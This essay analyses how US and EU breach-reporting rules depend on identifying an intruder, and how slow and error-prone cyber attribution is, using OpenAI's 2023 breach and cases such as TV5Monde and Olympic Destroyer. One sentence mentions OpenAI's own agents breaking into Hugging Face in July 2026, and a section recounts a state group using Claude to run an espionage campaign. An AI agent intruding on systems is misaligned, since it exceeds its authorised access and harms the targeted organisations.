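The directive does not list AI developers as a sector, but it covers cloud computing providers, and many AI developers arguably qualify because they sell access to models over the internet. A Commission regulation of October 2024 lists the incidents that count as significant for these providers, including any that has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets. None of the AI-specific laws has an equivalent. A forum in which engineers discuss unreleased technology would very likely contain trade secrets, so a developer that counts as a cloud provider would have to report a repeat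 of the 2023 breach within a day, whoever the hacker was.

It is unclear how many developers count as cloud providers. The directive defines a cloud service as remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", which fits a model offered through a programming interface better than it fits a research laboratory. A developer could also argue that its messaging system was unrelated to the service it sells. But the regulation's list refers to the company's own trade secrets and does not limit them to those stored on customer-facing systems.

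The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to far more companies but only to personal data. Under Article 33, a company must notify its data protection authority of a "personal data breach" without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The definition covers accidental as well as unlawful loss or disclosure, so a breach need not have a culprit. The notice must describe the kind of breach, roughly how many people and records it affects, the likely consequences and the company's response, but Article 33 does not require it to say who the intruder was. A company that lacks some of the required information can supply it in phases.

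The duty has one exception, for breaches "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms, and the recipient's identity can affect whether it applies. Guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, give the example of a company that mistakenly sends data to someone it knows and trusts to return or destroy it, which may remove the risk. The board rates the risk higher when the data is in the hands of people whose intentions are unknown or possibly malicious. So a company can use what it knows about a recipient to justify not notifying, but its ignorance counts against it. OpenAI's executives reasoned the opposite way in 2023, when they took reassurance from knowing of no ties between the intruder and a foreign state.

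The GDPR would probably not have changed what OpenAI did, because the hacker took no customer data and the company had not yet opened a European office. But a staff forum contains employees' names and messages, which are personal data, so a developer with European staff might now have to consider whether the GDPR requires it to report a similar breach. Such a breach might pose little risk to the employees even if the technical content was very valuable.

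### Contractors that hold defence information

The Pentagon imposes its reporting duty through a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. Contractors must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it if it affects a system holding certain unclassified defence information, the information itself, or the contractor's ability to provide support the contract designates as operationally critical. The clause defines an incident as actions taken through computer networks that result in a compromise or an "actual or potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information. A contractor therefore has to report even if it cannot tell whether the intruder took anything.

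The clause also gives the Pentagon a role in the investigation. The contractor must review its systems for signs of compromise, preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days, and submit any malicious software it isolates. If the Pentagon asks, the contractor must also give it access to the information or equipment it needs for its own forensic analysis. The reporting form has space for the intruder's techniques and for a narrative, where the contractor can say whom it suspects. That suspicion does not affect the deadline, and government specialists can check it.

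OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million in the summer of 2025, so the clause is relevant to frontier developers. It covers only defence information, however, so a developer would not have to report a hacker who reached its research notes and nothing belonging to the Pentagon. CISA's draft rule would narrow that gap by covering every contractor subject to the Pentagon's reporting duty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for DIB Contractors Under CIRCIA* (2024), warned small defence contractors not to expect an exemption.

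Civilian contractors will likely have a similar duty soon. Rules for companies that handle sensitive but unclassified federal information will require them to report breaches within 72 hours, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026).

### Banks: a higher threshold when there is no suspect

American banks report suspected crimes on a confidential form called a suspicious activity report, which goes to the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The rule for national banks, 12 CFR 21.11, covers known or suspected federal crimes committed against the bank or through it, and a successful hack would normally be one. Whether the bank must report then depends partly on whether it can identify anyone:

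- if it has "a substantial basis for identifying" one of its own directors, employees or agents, it must report a crime involving any amount;
- if it has such a basis for identifying any other possible suspect, it must report from $5,000;
- if it has no suspect, it must report from $25,000.

The rule gives no reason for these figures, but they make sense for investigators, who can easily pursue a small theft when they have a suspect's name but seldom get results without one. A dishonest employee is a danger to the bank whatever the amount.

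A bank also gets more time to report when it has no suspect. It normally has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting facts that may require a report. If it had no suspect on the day of detection, it may take another 30 days to identify one, but it must file within 60 days of detection. If the crime is ongoing or otherwise needs immediate attention, the bank must telephone law enforcement and its regulator immediately and still file the written report on time.

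The bank rule resembles a two-part rule for large losses and an attribution-based rule for small ones. Between $5,000 and $25,000, a bank that never identifies a suspect never has to report, so a bank that would rather not report has little reason to search hard for one. Above $25,000, failing to identify a suspect delays the report by at most a month. At any amount, the bank's view of whom the suspect works for doesn't affect its duty to report, unless the suspect works for the bank itself.

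Banks must also tell their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a cyber incident has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, their operations, regardless of who caused it.

### Nuclear plants: suspected insiders and early signs

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on cyber security events, 10 CFR 73.77, covers the computer systems that support a plant's safety, security and emergency functions. The operator must notify the commission within one hour of discovering a cyber attack that harmed those functions, and within four hours of discovering one that could have harmed them.

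Another four-hour notice depends on who was responsible. It covers a "suspected or actual cyber attack" by people who have physical or electronic access to the protected systems, even if the attack could not have caused harm. The commission presumably wants early notice of these attacks because insiders already have the access that outsiders would have to gain.

Operators also have eight hours to report observed behaviour, activities or statements that "may indicate intelligence gathering or pre-operational planning" for a cyber attack on those systems. At that stage the operator is unlikely to know the person or the purpose, and the word "may" means it does not have to work out who is gathering intelligence, or for whom, before it notifies. Operators must also tell the commission within four hours if they have notified another agency, such as the FBI, about a cyber security event on these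 systems that they would not otherwise have to report.

The rule has no separate notice for intrusions by foreign states, so an operator would have the same deadlines whether it suspected a foreign government or a lone hobbyist.

### Cleared contractors and "possible" espionage

The closest thing to an attribution-based rule applies to companies with a facility clearance, which lets them work with classified information. Under 32 CFR 117.8, they must promptly send the FBI a written report of information about "actual, probable, or possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism, or subversive activities" at any of their locations, with a copy to the agency that oversees the clearance. They may report by phone first but must follow up in writing.

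Espionage usually implies a sponsor, so the company has to form some view of who the intruder is or works for, but a weak view is enough. The list includes "possible" as well as "probable", so a company that thinks an ordinary criminal is more likely but cannot rule out a spy should report. This largely removes the risk that a company fails to report because it misjudged the intruder.

How far the word "possible" removes the danger depends on how it is read. Almost any intrusion by an unknown person could be spying, so on a literal reading a cleared company would have to report nearly all of them. But the text refers to "information" concerning possible espionage, which a company could reasonably take to mean that something must point towards a spy. On that narrower reading, a company that investigated little would find nothing to report. The OpenAI executives' view of the 2023 hacker might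 also have been enough to justify not reporting, had the company held a clearance and been subject to the rule.

Other parts of the same regulation close some of the gap. Cleared contractors must report efforts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to get unauthorised access to classified information. They must also report suspected compromises of such information and cyber incidents on systems approved to hold it, whoever is responsible. Only the espionage clause covers unclassified research, which for a cleared AI developer would include most of its model designs. It is also debatable whether "espionage" in the regulation covers the theft of a company's commercial secrets for a foreign government.

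### One unexplained copy, two rules

Suppose a security team discovers at nine in the morning on 1 March that someone used a valid employee account over the weekend to copy several thousand internal files to an outside server. The employee denies it. Someone may have stolen the password, or the employee may be lying, and the team cannot tell which from the logs. The copying has stopped.

If the company is a national bank, it has to estimate what the files were worth; suppose they were worth $12,000. The use of the employee's account is some evidence against the employee, but passwords are often stolen, so it may not be a "substantial basis" for identifying a suspect, in which case the bank need not file. If investigators find the files on the employee's home computer on 20 March, the bank must report, whatever the amount. The 30 days run from the detection of facts that may require a report,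 and the bank could argue that no such facts existed until 20 March.

At $40,000, the bank can no longer make that argument. It must file by 31 March, or by 30 April if it uses the extra time to look for a suspect, even if it has learned nothing more by then.

If the company runs a nuclear plant, the location of the files matters and their value does not. If they came from a payroll server with no link to plant systems, the operator would probably not have to notify the commission under this rule. If they came from a network that supports plant safety, the account itself would raise the suspicion of an insider with access, and the operator would have until one in the afternoon to notify the commission. The operator could not wait to establish whether the employee was lying, because the deadline runs from the suspicion. If the files sat on an office server but contained drawings of the plant's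 control systems, the copying might indicate intelligence gathering, and the operator would have until five.

The table shows how the duties would change if the team had better evidence on the morning of discovery. The plant entries apply if the files came from a protected network and the access could not have harmed any plant function.

| Evidence about the culprit | National bank | Nuclear plant |
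|---|---|---|
| None | File if the loss is $25,000 or more, by 30 April at the latest | Notify within 8 hours if the copying may be reconnaissance |
| Points to an outside criminal | File if the loss is $5,000 or more, by 31 March | Notify within 8 hours if the copying may be reconnaissance |
| Points to a foreign government | Same as for an outside criminal | Notify within 8 hours, since reconnaissance is likely |
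| Points to the employee | File whatever the amount, by 31 March | Notify within 4 hours |

A frontier developer's research files would almost always be worth more than $25,000, though the developer might struggle to put a figure on them. A rule copied from the banks would therefore have required OpenAI to report the 2023 breach within 60 days. If the executives knew who the hacker was, they would have had a suspect, and the deadline would have been 30 days. The nuclear rule's deadlines would be harder to copy because they depend on a clear boundary around the systems that matter, and a developer's research seldom has one.

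### Public disclosure by listed companies

The Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents on Form 8-K, the form for urgent company news, since December 2023. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under Item 1.05 of the form, a company has four business days after determining that an incident is material to publish its nature, scope, timing and material effects.

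The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, so a company could gain time by delaying that decision. The SEC's instructions require the company to make it "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. If some required details are still missing at the deadline, the company must say so in its filing and add them in an amendment.

Item 1.05 does not require a company to name the intruder, though some companies do. In a January 2024 filing, Microsoft attributed a breach of its corporate email to a "nation-state associated threat actor." The intruder's identity can still affect whether a breach is material. Stolen design secrets would hurt a developer more if a competitor had them than if a curious individual did, and the SEC said when it adopted the rule that harm to a company's competitiveness may be a material impact. Executives who believed the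 intruder was a harmless individual could therefore conclude in good faith that the breach was not material and did not have to be reported.

The company has much less say over whether disclosure can be delayed. If the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and notifies the SEC in writing, the company may wait up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend this by another 30 days and, in extraordinary circumstances involving national security, by a final 60 days. Any further delay requires an SEC order. If the determination doesn't come in time, the four-day deadline stands.

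A company that wants to delay disclosure must request it, normally through the FBI, which asks for a description of the incident and any confirmed or suspected attribution. The company can answer "unknown", because the Attorney General decides whether disclosure would be dangerous. A listed developer that wants to keep a breach quiet therefore has a strong reason to call the FBI within days. OpenAI was a private company in 2023, so it had no such reason, and its own executives made the national security judgement that Item 1.05 leaves to the Attorney General.

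The rule's future is in doubt. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to rescind Item 1.05 and the matching requirement for foreign companies. Critics object that the rule can force a victim to announce a breach while it is still fighting the intruder. The consultancy RANE describes the disclosure regime in *The Uncertain Future of the SEC's Cybersecurity Rules*. The rule was still in force in September 2026, when Fein and colleagues included SEC disclosure among the existing duties that companies should prepare to meet alongside CIRCIA.

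While it remains in force, the rule will bind any frontier developer that lists its shares in the United States. It already binds Alphabet, Google's parent, but may have less effect there because the theft of one laboratory's research might not be material to a group that earns most of its money from advertising. A company whose value lies almost entirely in its models would find the same theft much harder to dismiss as immaterial. A developer that goes public will also need a way to estimate quickly what a leaked training method is worth, because it could not wait to learn who had the method before deciding whether the theft was material.

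## How is an intruder identified, and how long does it take?

Investigators often need weeks or months to identify a capable intruder, and sometimes they never do. Most reporting deadlines fall between 24 hours and 15 days, so a company that reports on time will often not yet know who the intruder is.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, treat attribution as a matter of degree. They find that investigators tend to become less certain as they move from technical questions, such as how the intruder got in, to political ones, such as who ordered it. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Herbert Lin argues that whether the machine, the person or the sponsor matters most depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A security team needs to identify the machine to block it, a prosecutor needs a person, and a counterintelligence agency needs the sponsor. A company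 can therefore finish its own work without identifying the person or sponsor, which is what most interests the government.

### From a log entry to a sponsor

An investigation usually starts with a trace called an indicator of compromise, such as a server address that other victims have reported, a file that matches known malicious software, or a suspicious pattern of behaviour. Investigators then use the logs to work out how the intruder got in, which machines they moved through and what they copied. Logs often contain this information, but an intruder can delete them or change their timestamps. If the intruder used a stolen password, the logs show only the employee it belongs to.

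Programmers reuse code, so investigators can use malicious software to link one intrusion to another. The rarer the shared code, the stronger the link. Researchers were reasonably certain that the people who wrote Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, also wrote a spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. In April 2017, by contrast, an anonymous group published EternalBlue, an attack tool reportedly developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). By the end of June, both North Korean and Russian hackers had used it. From then on, finding EternalBlue in an attack was almost no help in identifying the attacker.

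The next clue is infrastructure, the servers and internet addresses from which the intruder works. Hackers often reuse servers to save money, which can help investigators link several intrusions. A hosting company may hold registration details and logs for a rented server, while a server the hackers maintain themselves may reveal their location. A hijacked computer leads investigators first to its innocent owner. American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution* explains that intruders can also hide behind virtual private networks or impersonate other computers.

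Working hours and language offer further hints. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the hackers' remote servers were active during business hours in Shanghai and went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. The security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang and Spanish language settings in a spying tool called Careto. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of evidence useful but easy to fake. For example, Jon DiMaggio, who wrote a book on cyberwarfare, said in TechTarget's *Why it's difficult to attribute nation-state attacks* that the malware used against the Democratic National Committee in 2016 had French traces that someone had planted "to throw people off".

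Intruders' mistakes are more reliable evidence because they are unintentional. The operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, promoted it under a username that he had once used in a post containing his real email address. Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from such mistakes. Attribution therefore works worst against careful intruders, who are likely to include the best-resourced state services.

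Investigators also ask who would want what the intruder took. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, product designs suggest competitors in countries that practise economic espionage, and military plans suggest an intelligence agency. Unreleased AI research could interest all three, as well as a curious hobbyist. Motives can also be mixed. Zeltser, in *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, cites APT41, a Chinese group that has both spied for the state and stolen for profit, to show how hard it is to infer a motive from the choice of victims.

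Analysts then compare the intrusion with others and group those that seem to be the work of the same attacker. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how the security firm's analysts sort evidence by attacker, tools, infrastructure and victims. They score each item, giving less weight to a server address that anyone could rent than to a custom-built tool. They give a cluster of intrusions a temporary name, then a permanent one if the evidence holds up. Two firms may disagree about which intrusions belong to the same campaign. Criminals make the grouping harder by copying techniques that researchers have published about state groups, according to DiMaggio. A company that can study only its own intrusion cannot take this step because it has nothing to compare it with.

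Naming a person may then connect the cluster to an organisation. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike, noticed a hacker who used the handle "cpyy". Registration data linked the handle to a man named Chen Ping, and an online photo album linked Chen to a building in Shanghai that was the headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing, but report that analysts at two other leading firms, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online personas. An impostor could borrow a handle or set up a false account.

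The last step, naming a sponsor, depends least on technical evidence. Code rarely reveals who ordered or paid for an attack, so investigators have to rely on judgement, and their expectations can influence the result. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without enough evidence, that Iran directed them. A victim company's interests could influence its judgement too. *Draw me like one of your French APTs* (2019) points out that a breached company may gain by calling its attacker sophisticated, since customers can forgive a loss to spies more easily than a loss to an amateur. A company that wants to avoid a federal investigation would have the opposite incentive. Nothing published about OpenAI's 2023 breach shows that either incentive affected its executives.

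Faking all of these clues consistently is much harder than faking any one of them. States may also be reluctant to pose as one another. Kevin Mandia, then chief executive of the security firm Mandiant, called this "one of the last rules of the playground", according to SC Media's *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*. But an intruder can often avoid identification by leaving too little evidence, which is easier than framing someone else.

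### Low, moderate and high confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* in 2018. In ODNI's *Cyber Threat Framework*, a web page that introduces the guide, the office presents it as a set of good practices and a simple scheme for describing attribution when information is incomplete or contradictory. The guide covers most of the same evidence as Rid and Buchanan: the intruder's methods, malware, infrastructure and intent, along with reports from outside sources such as security firms. It also asks analysts to attach a confidence level to their conclusion. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises the levels as follows:

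- High confidence means that investigators believe "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the named party was responsible and see no viable alternative.
- Moderate confidence means that the evidence is clear and convincing but other explanations remain possible.
- Low confidence means that the evidence points to a particular actor but has significant gaps.

These phrases come from the courtroom, but Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* notes that intelligence assessments do not follow the courts' standard of proof. The security company Sophos, which bases its scale on ODNI's, warns in *Confidence assessment* that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong.

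Confidence is also different from probability. An analyst might think it "very likely" that a state was behind an intrusion but have low confidence in that view because it rests on a single source. US intelligence standards prohibit analysts from stating both in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers.

The press accounts of the 2023 breach give no confidence level for the OpenAI executives' belief that the hacker was acting alone. If their confidence was low, they knew there were large gaps in their evidence, and the hacker could have had a sponsor they had not detected.

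The Congressional Research Service also ranks attribution claims by source, with court verdicts first, followed by indictments and official statements. Security firms come next because they usually publish evidence but seldom have access to classified information. Press reports that rely on unnamed officials follow. Claims by victims and on social media come last, labeled "conjecture" because they rarely include evidence or analysis. A rule that depends on the victim's view of the intruder would therefore depend on the weakest kind of claim in this ranking. The ranking somewhat underrates claims by the largest AI developers, though, since some of them employ threat analysts as experienced as those at security firms.

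### What governments can add

A breached company sees its own logs, any malware the intruder left and the addresses the intruder connected from. If it hires a security firm, it also gains the firm's knowledge of other intrusions. Governments can draw on far more information. Slides for *Enhanced Attribution*, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, show the victim's data alongside intercepted communications, informants, satellite imagery and hackers' personal activity online. The programme's aim was to connect the technical traces of an operation with the people who ran it.

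The first large state hacking campaign that investigators uncovered, known as Moonlight Maze, was an early test of this approach. In 1998 US officials learned that someone was copying files from the Pentagon, NASA, universities and defence contractors. The FBI was overwhelmed at first, but from early 1999 a military task force helped by combining the FBI's forensic data with intercepts and informants' reports. It also checked old aerial and satellite images of suspect buildings for new communications equipment. This wider evidence, almost none of which a company could have collected on its own, led investigators to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

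Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with a high level of certainty. They also note that companies publish the most useful and detailed attribution reports, partly because they compete with one another. Governments also need information from victims. For example, an agency that has intercepted a conversation about an unnamed American laboratory may not know which one it is until that laboratory reports a breach.

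An early report can therefore improve attribution, as well as passing on what the company already believes. The agency can ask a hosting company for rental records before the host deletes them, watch the intruder's servers while they are still in use, and compare the addresses with those in other victims' reports. Rid and Buchanan count available time among the main limits on the quality of attribution. A company that waits to report until it has identified the intruder leaves the agency less time for this work.

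Confidential notification has an advantage over public disclosure because it lets officials choose when to publicize the intrusion. Publicity can bring in new evidence, as other researchers examine the same code, but it also warns the intruder. After Kaspersky published its report on Careto in February 2014, the hackers dismantled their operation within an hour.

Reporting an incident early does not guarantee that the intruder will be identified. Agencies have too few investigators for the number of incidents, and they tend to focus on those that cause visible damage. The theft of research notes often causes no visible damage for years. Officials who do identify the culprit may not disclose the name, since Kuehn (2023) observes that governments often decide against naming the states behind attacks.

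### How long detection takes

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of its 2025 investigations. The median intrusion went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for cyber espionage and for North Korean workers who had got IT jobs under false identities. The victims were organisations that called in Mandiant, so the figures may not represent intrusions in general.

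Spies thus went unnoticed in the median network for about four months. Legal deadlines generally start at discovery, so discovering an intrusion late does not put the victim in breach, but evidence is lost in the meantime. Intrusions involving Brickstorm, a hidden access tool that hackers install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. A company that keeps logs for the standard 90 days would have lost the record of the first 300 days, including how the hacker got in. Such equipment also has little storage and cannot run normal security tools, so it often leaves investigators with few traces (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

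Outsiders also discover many intrusions. Organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and another organisation told them in 34 per cent. The attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14 per cent. They did so in 44 per cent of ransomware cases, where criminals lock up files and demand money. Spies have no reason to name themselves, but extortionists need their victims to contact them, so they often give a group name within hours, although it may be false.

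### From detection to a name

There is less systematic data on the second delay, from detection to attribution. ODNI's guide explains that the work often takes weeks or months, although agencies can sometimes name a culprit within hours, with varying confidence. Some well-known cases give an idea of the range:

| Intrusion | Discovered | Publicly attributed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | 19 December 2014, by the FBI, to North Korea | 25 days |
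| Democratic National Committee | Late April 2016 | 7 October 2016, by the US government, to Russia | Over 5 months |
| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | December 2017, by the White House, to North Korea | 7 months |
| NotPetya | 27 June 2017 | 15 February 2018, by the White House, to Russia's military | Over 7 months |
| SolarWinds | December 2020 | 15 April 2021, by the White House, to Russia's foreign intelligence service | 4 months |
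| Microsoft's corporate email | 12 January 2024 | 19 January 2024, by Microsoft, to a Russian state group | 7 days |

Only Microsoft would have had a name for its intruder before a 15-day deadline, and none of these victims would have had an official one within 72 hours. Few companies could match Microsoft's speed, because it had tracked the same group for years and runs one of the world's largest security businesses.

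The table probably overstates how long investigators needed, because governments do not publish an attribution as soon as they reach one. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* recounts that private security firms blamed Russia for the Democratic National Committee breach in the summer of 2016, months before the official statement. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said that when the White House publicly blames someone, as it did over Sony and NotPetya, officials are "100 percent" confident. Reaching that level of confidence takes longer than forming a useful suspicion about who was responsible. A company needs only a suspicion to decide whether to call the FBI, but it may not have one by the third day.

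Famous cases also leave out the intrusions that nobody solves, and their share is hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service searched US government websites for attacks on American targets between 2012 and 2024 and listed 44 state campaigns and 33 criminal ones that the government had attributed. The list is not comprehensive, but 77 attributions in 13 years is few. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 official attributions by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States. Both counts include only what governments chose to announce, so they show that official public attribution is rare, but not how many intrusions go unsolved.

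Mandiant classed 41 per cent of the clusters of hacking activity it observed in 2025 as financially motivated and 16 per cent as espionage. The other 43 per cent fitted neither category. Some of these presumably had another motive, such as political protest, and in others the analysts probably could not tell. Even with full access to its clients' networks, Mandiant seems to have been unable to establish the purpose of many intruders, and an intruder's purpose is usually easier to establish than their employer.

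### Anthropic names a Chinese state group

In mid-September 2025, the frontier AI developer Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model Claude. The users were running an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and they got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In a report published on 13 November, the company assessed "with high confidence" that the users were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002.

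The report described the campaign's methods in some detail but gave little evidence for the attribution. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the news site CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The users also kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to pause for a Chinese holiday. Anthropic therefore relied on familiar kinds of evidence, though malware contributed less because the users relied mostly on open-source tools that anyone can download.

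Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses. Without them, other companies could not search their networks for the group, and outsiders could not check the attribution. Some critics also doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed, and suspected the company of advertising its model's abilities. China rejected the accusation. Anthropic corrected one error, which did not affect the attribution. It had first written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands in total, often several per second.

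The complaint about evidence is fair. Companies sometimes hold back indicators to protect their methods or an investigation, but readers then have to take "high confidence" on trust and cannot tell whether Anthropic uses the term as ODNI does. Activity during office hours is weak evidence on its own, and the overlap with earlier Chinese operations would be the strongest part of the case if outsiders could examine it.

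Anthropic was also in a better position than most victims because the spies were its customers, so it could study their accounts and the instructions they had typed. A developer that finds a stranger in its messaging system has no such record. Even so, Anthropic needed ten days to map the campaign, and the five-day deadline in the EU's code of practice would have expired halfway through. Anthropic worked with the authorities during those ten days and released its public report two months after the first signs.

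## How often is attribution wrong?

Nobody knows how often attribution is wrong. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need a representative sample of intrusions whose culprits have been confirmed, and such confirmation is rare. Hackers who work for a state seldom stand trial or confess, and their governments deny involvement, as China did after Anthropic's 2025 report.

Public attributions are also an unrepresentative sample. Governments and security firms mostly publish the ones they feel sure of, about intrusions that attracted attention. If a company decides its intruder was a lone hobbyist, fixes the vulnerability and publishes nothing, outsiders can't check its judgement. A reporting rule based on attribution would depend on these private judgements. OpenAI's view of its 2023 hacker is one of the few to have become public.

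It is also unclear what should count as an error, because investigators can identify the right machine or person and still miss the sponsor. That could easily have happened at Yahoo, where Russian intelligence officers worked with hired criminals. Since July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators can also err by assuming that the intruder was a person.

For an attribution-based rule, the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. A company that mistakes a teenager for a foreign spy files a report that officials did not need. A state-linked intrusion generally goes unreported only when the victim blames a private person or group. A company that blames the wrong foreign government still has to report, unless the rule applies only to certain countries.

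### States that passed for someone else

On 8 April 2015, hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and filled its website and social media accounts with jihadist propaganda. They called themselves the CyberCaliphate and claimed to represent Islamic State. Two months later, a judicial source told AFP that investigators were looking at "a group of Russian hackers" known as APT28, according to SecurityWeek. A spokeswoman for the Paris prosecutor confirmed the "Russian angle" (The Washington Times, 2015).

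Technical evidence changed the investigators' minds. DW's *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack* (2015) mentions "digital traces" that led to Russia, and FireEye found that the CyberCaliphate's website shared hosting infrastructure with APT28. At first, Rik Ferguson of the security firm Trend Micro thought that two unrelated groups, one of spies and one of activists, had most likely broken into the same network, according to a news report that Packet Storm reposted. His objection was reasonable, because finding a spy's malware in a network does not prove that the spy also caused the damage.

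TV5Monde's director-general, Yves Bigot, later told the BBC that Russian hackers were responsible. They had first entered the network on 23 January, eleven weeks before the blackout, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers, Not ISIS*. The first public correction came two months after the blackout, but the French government did not formally blame Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, until ten years after it, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (29 April 2025). It was the first time Paris had accused Moscow on the basis of its own intelligence, according to Global Voices' *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks on public services* (2025).

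In June 2015 Bigot said that he and his colleagues didn't have "the slightest idea" why the Russians would attack them. A victim company's executives may be poor judges of who would want to attack it, because they know their own business better than they know a foreign intelligence service's priorities. OpenAI's executives were better placed in one respect, since the value of AI research to foreign governments was well known in 2023.

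The initial misattribution of the TV5Monde attack did little harm to the investigation, because nobody could overlook a television network going off the air. Authorities would not see the theft of files from a staff forum in the same way. If the attackers had quietly stolen files and made a similar false claim of responsibility, and the law had required reports only of state intrusions, the French authorities might never have looked for APT28.

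The hackers behind Olympic Destroyer planted false clues in the malware, which disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Within days, researchers had several suspects. Intezer, a firm that specialises in recognising reused code, found links to China. Kaspersky found signs of both APT28 and Lazarus, a North Korean group, according to SecurityWeek. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) reported many leads but no conclusive attribution. The company's analysts suspected that the odd mixture of leads might be a false flag, meaning evidence planted to incriminate someone else or confuse investigators.

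Kaspersky's clue pointing to Lazarus seemed the strongest. It was a match in the "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a program to record which tools built it. Few people examine this header, so few would think to forge it. But Kaspersky's researchers then visited a victim's site in South Korea, where the attackers' motives and methods did not fit Lazarus. According to Kaspersky, they went back and checked each feature of the header by hand and found that it did not match the code. Kaspersky called it "the only reasonable conclusion" that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus program.

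Kaspersky announced the forgery on 8 March 2018, a month after the attack. The Japan Times (2018) reported that Vitaly Kamluk, a Kaspersky researcher, told reporters that attribution was "getting impossible". He had some reason for pessimism, because exposing the forgery had not revealed who made it. American officials had told the Washington Post in late February that Russian military intelligence was behind the attack. US prosecutors charged six of its officers in October 2020, two years and eight months after the opening ceremony, but none of them has stood trial.

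A victim that believed the false clues in Olympic Destroyer would have blamed North Korea, so it would still have had to report under a rule that covers intrusions by any foreign state. But the hackers could have copied the header of a criminal gang's malware just as easily. A victim fooled by that forgery would have had a strong technical match to the gang, so the rule would not have required it to report.

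Turla, a hacking group widely reported to be Russian, broke into an Iranian hacking group's operation and used tools it found there. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in January 2018 that Turla was using two hacking tools called Neuron and Nautilus. In October 2019, the NCSC and the NSA announced that the tools had come from the Iranian group (CISA, *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity*, 2019). The security firm Symantec identified that group as APT34. The NCSC had been right about who was using the tools, but its *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019) revised the earlier account of where they came from.

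The agencies found the overlap by examining several victims. NSA's *Turla Group Exploits Iranian APT To Expand Coverage Of Victims* (2019) reports that in some networks, the hidden program was installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and Turla's servers later connected to it. To connect, Turla must have had the Iranians' cryptographic keys. Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019) reports that Turla also used the Iranian group's control systems to install its own malware and could obtain the code needed to build its own "Iranian" tools.

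A victim that traced the first connection to Iran would have correctly identified who installed the program but missed the Russians, because evidence of one intruder gave it little reason to look for another. Similarly, if a state group took over a criminal's existing access to a developer's network, the developer might correctly identify the criminal, even obtain a confession, and conclude that no state was involved.

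Kevin Mandia said that states were reluctant to pose as one another, but the Olympic and Turla cases suggest that at least Russian groups are willing to do so. Only one of the three cases, TV5Monde, involved a state posing as a private group. Such disguises may not be rare, because a case enters the record only if someone overturns the first judgement, which leaves out the most successful disguises.

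### Individuals taken for states

In February 1998, intruders got into unclassified US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates, and officials feared that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. In an investigation called Solar Sunrise, the FBI used records and monitoring at internet providers to trace the intrusions to two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, within about three weeks. Agents searched their homes on 25 February. In March, Israeli police arrested Ehud Tenenbaum, an 18-year-old who had been coaching them.

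Officials suspected Iraq because of the attack's timing and one stretch of its route, and both were misleading. The teenagers happened to attack during a crisis, and intruders choose their routes. Officials probably also found Iraq plausible because they were already thinking about it, the kind of bias that Rid and Buchanan warned about.

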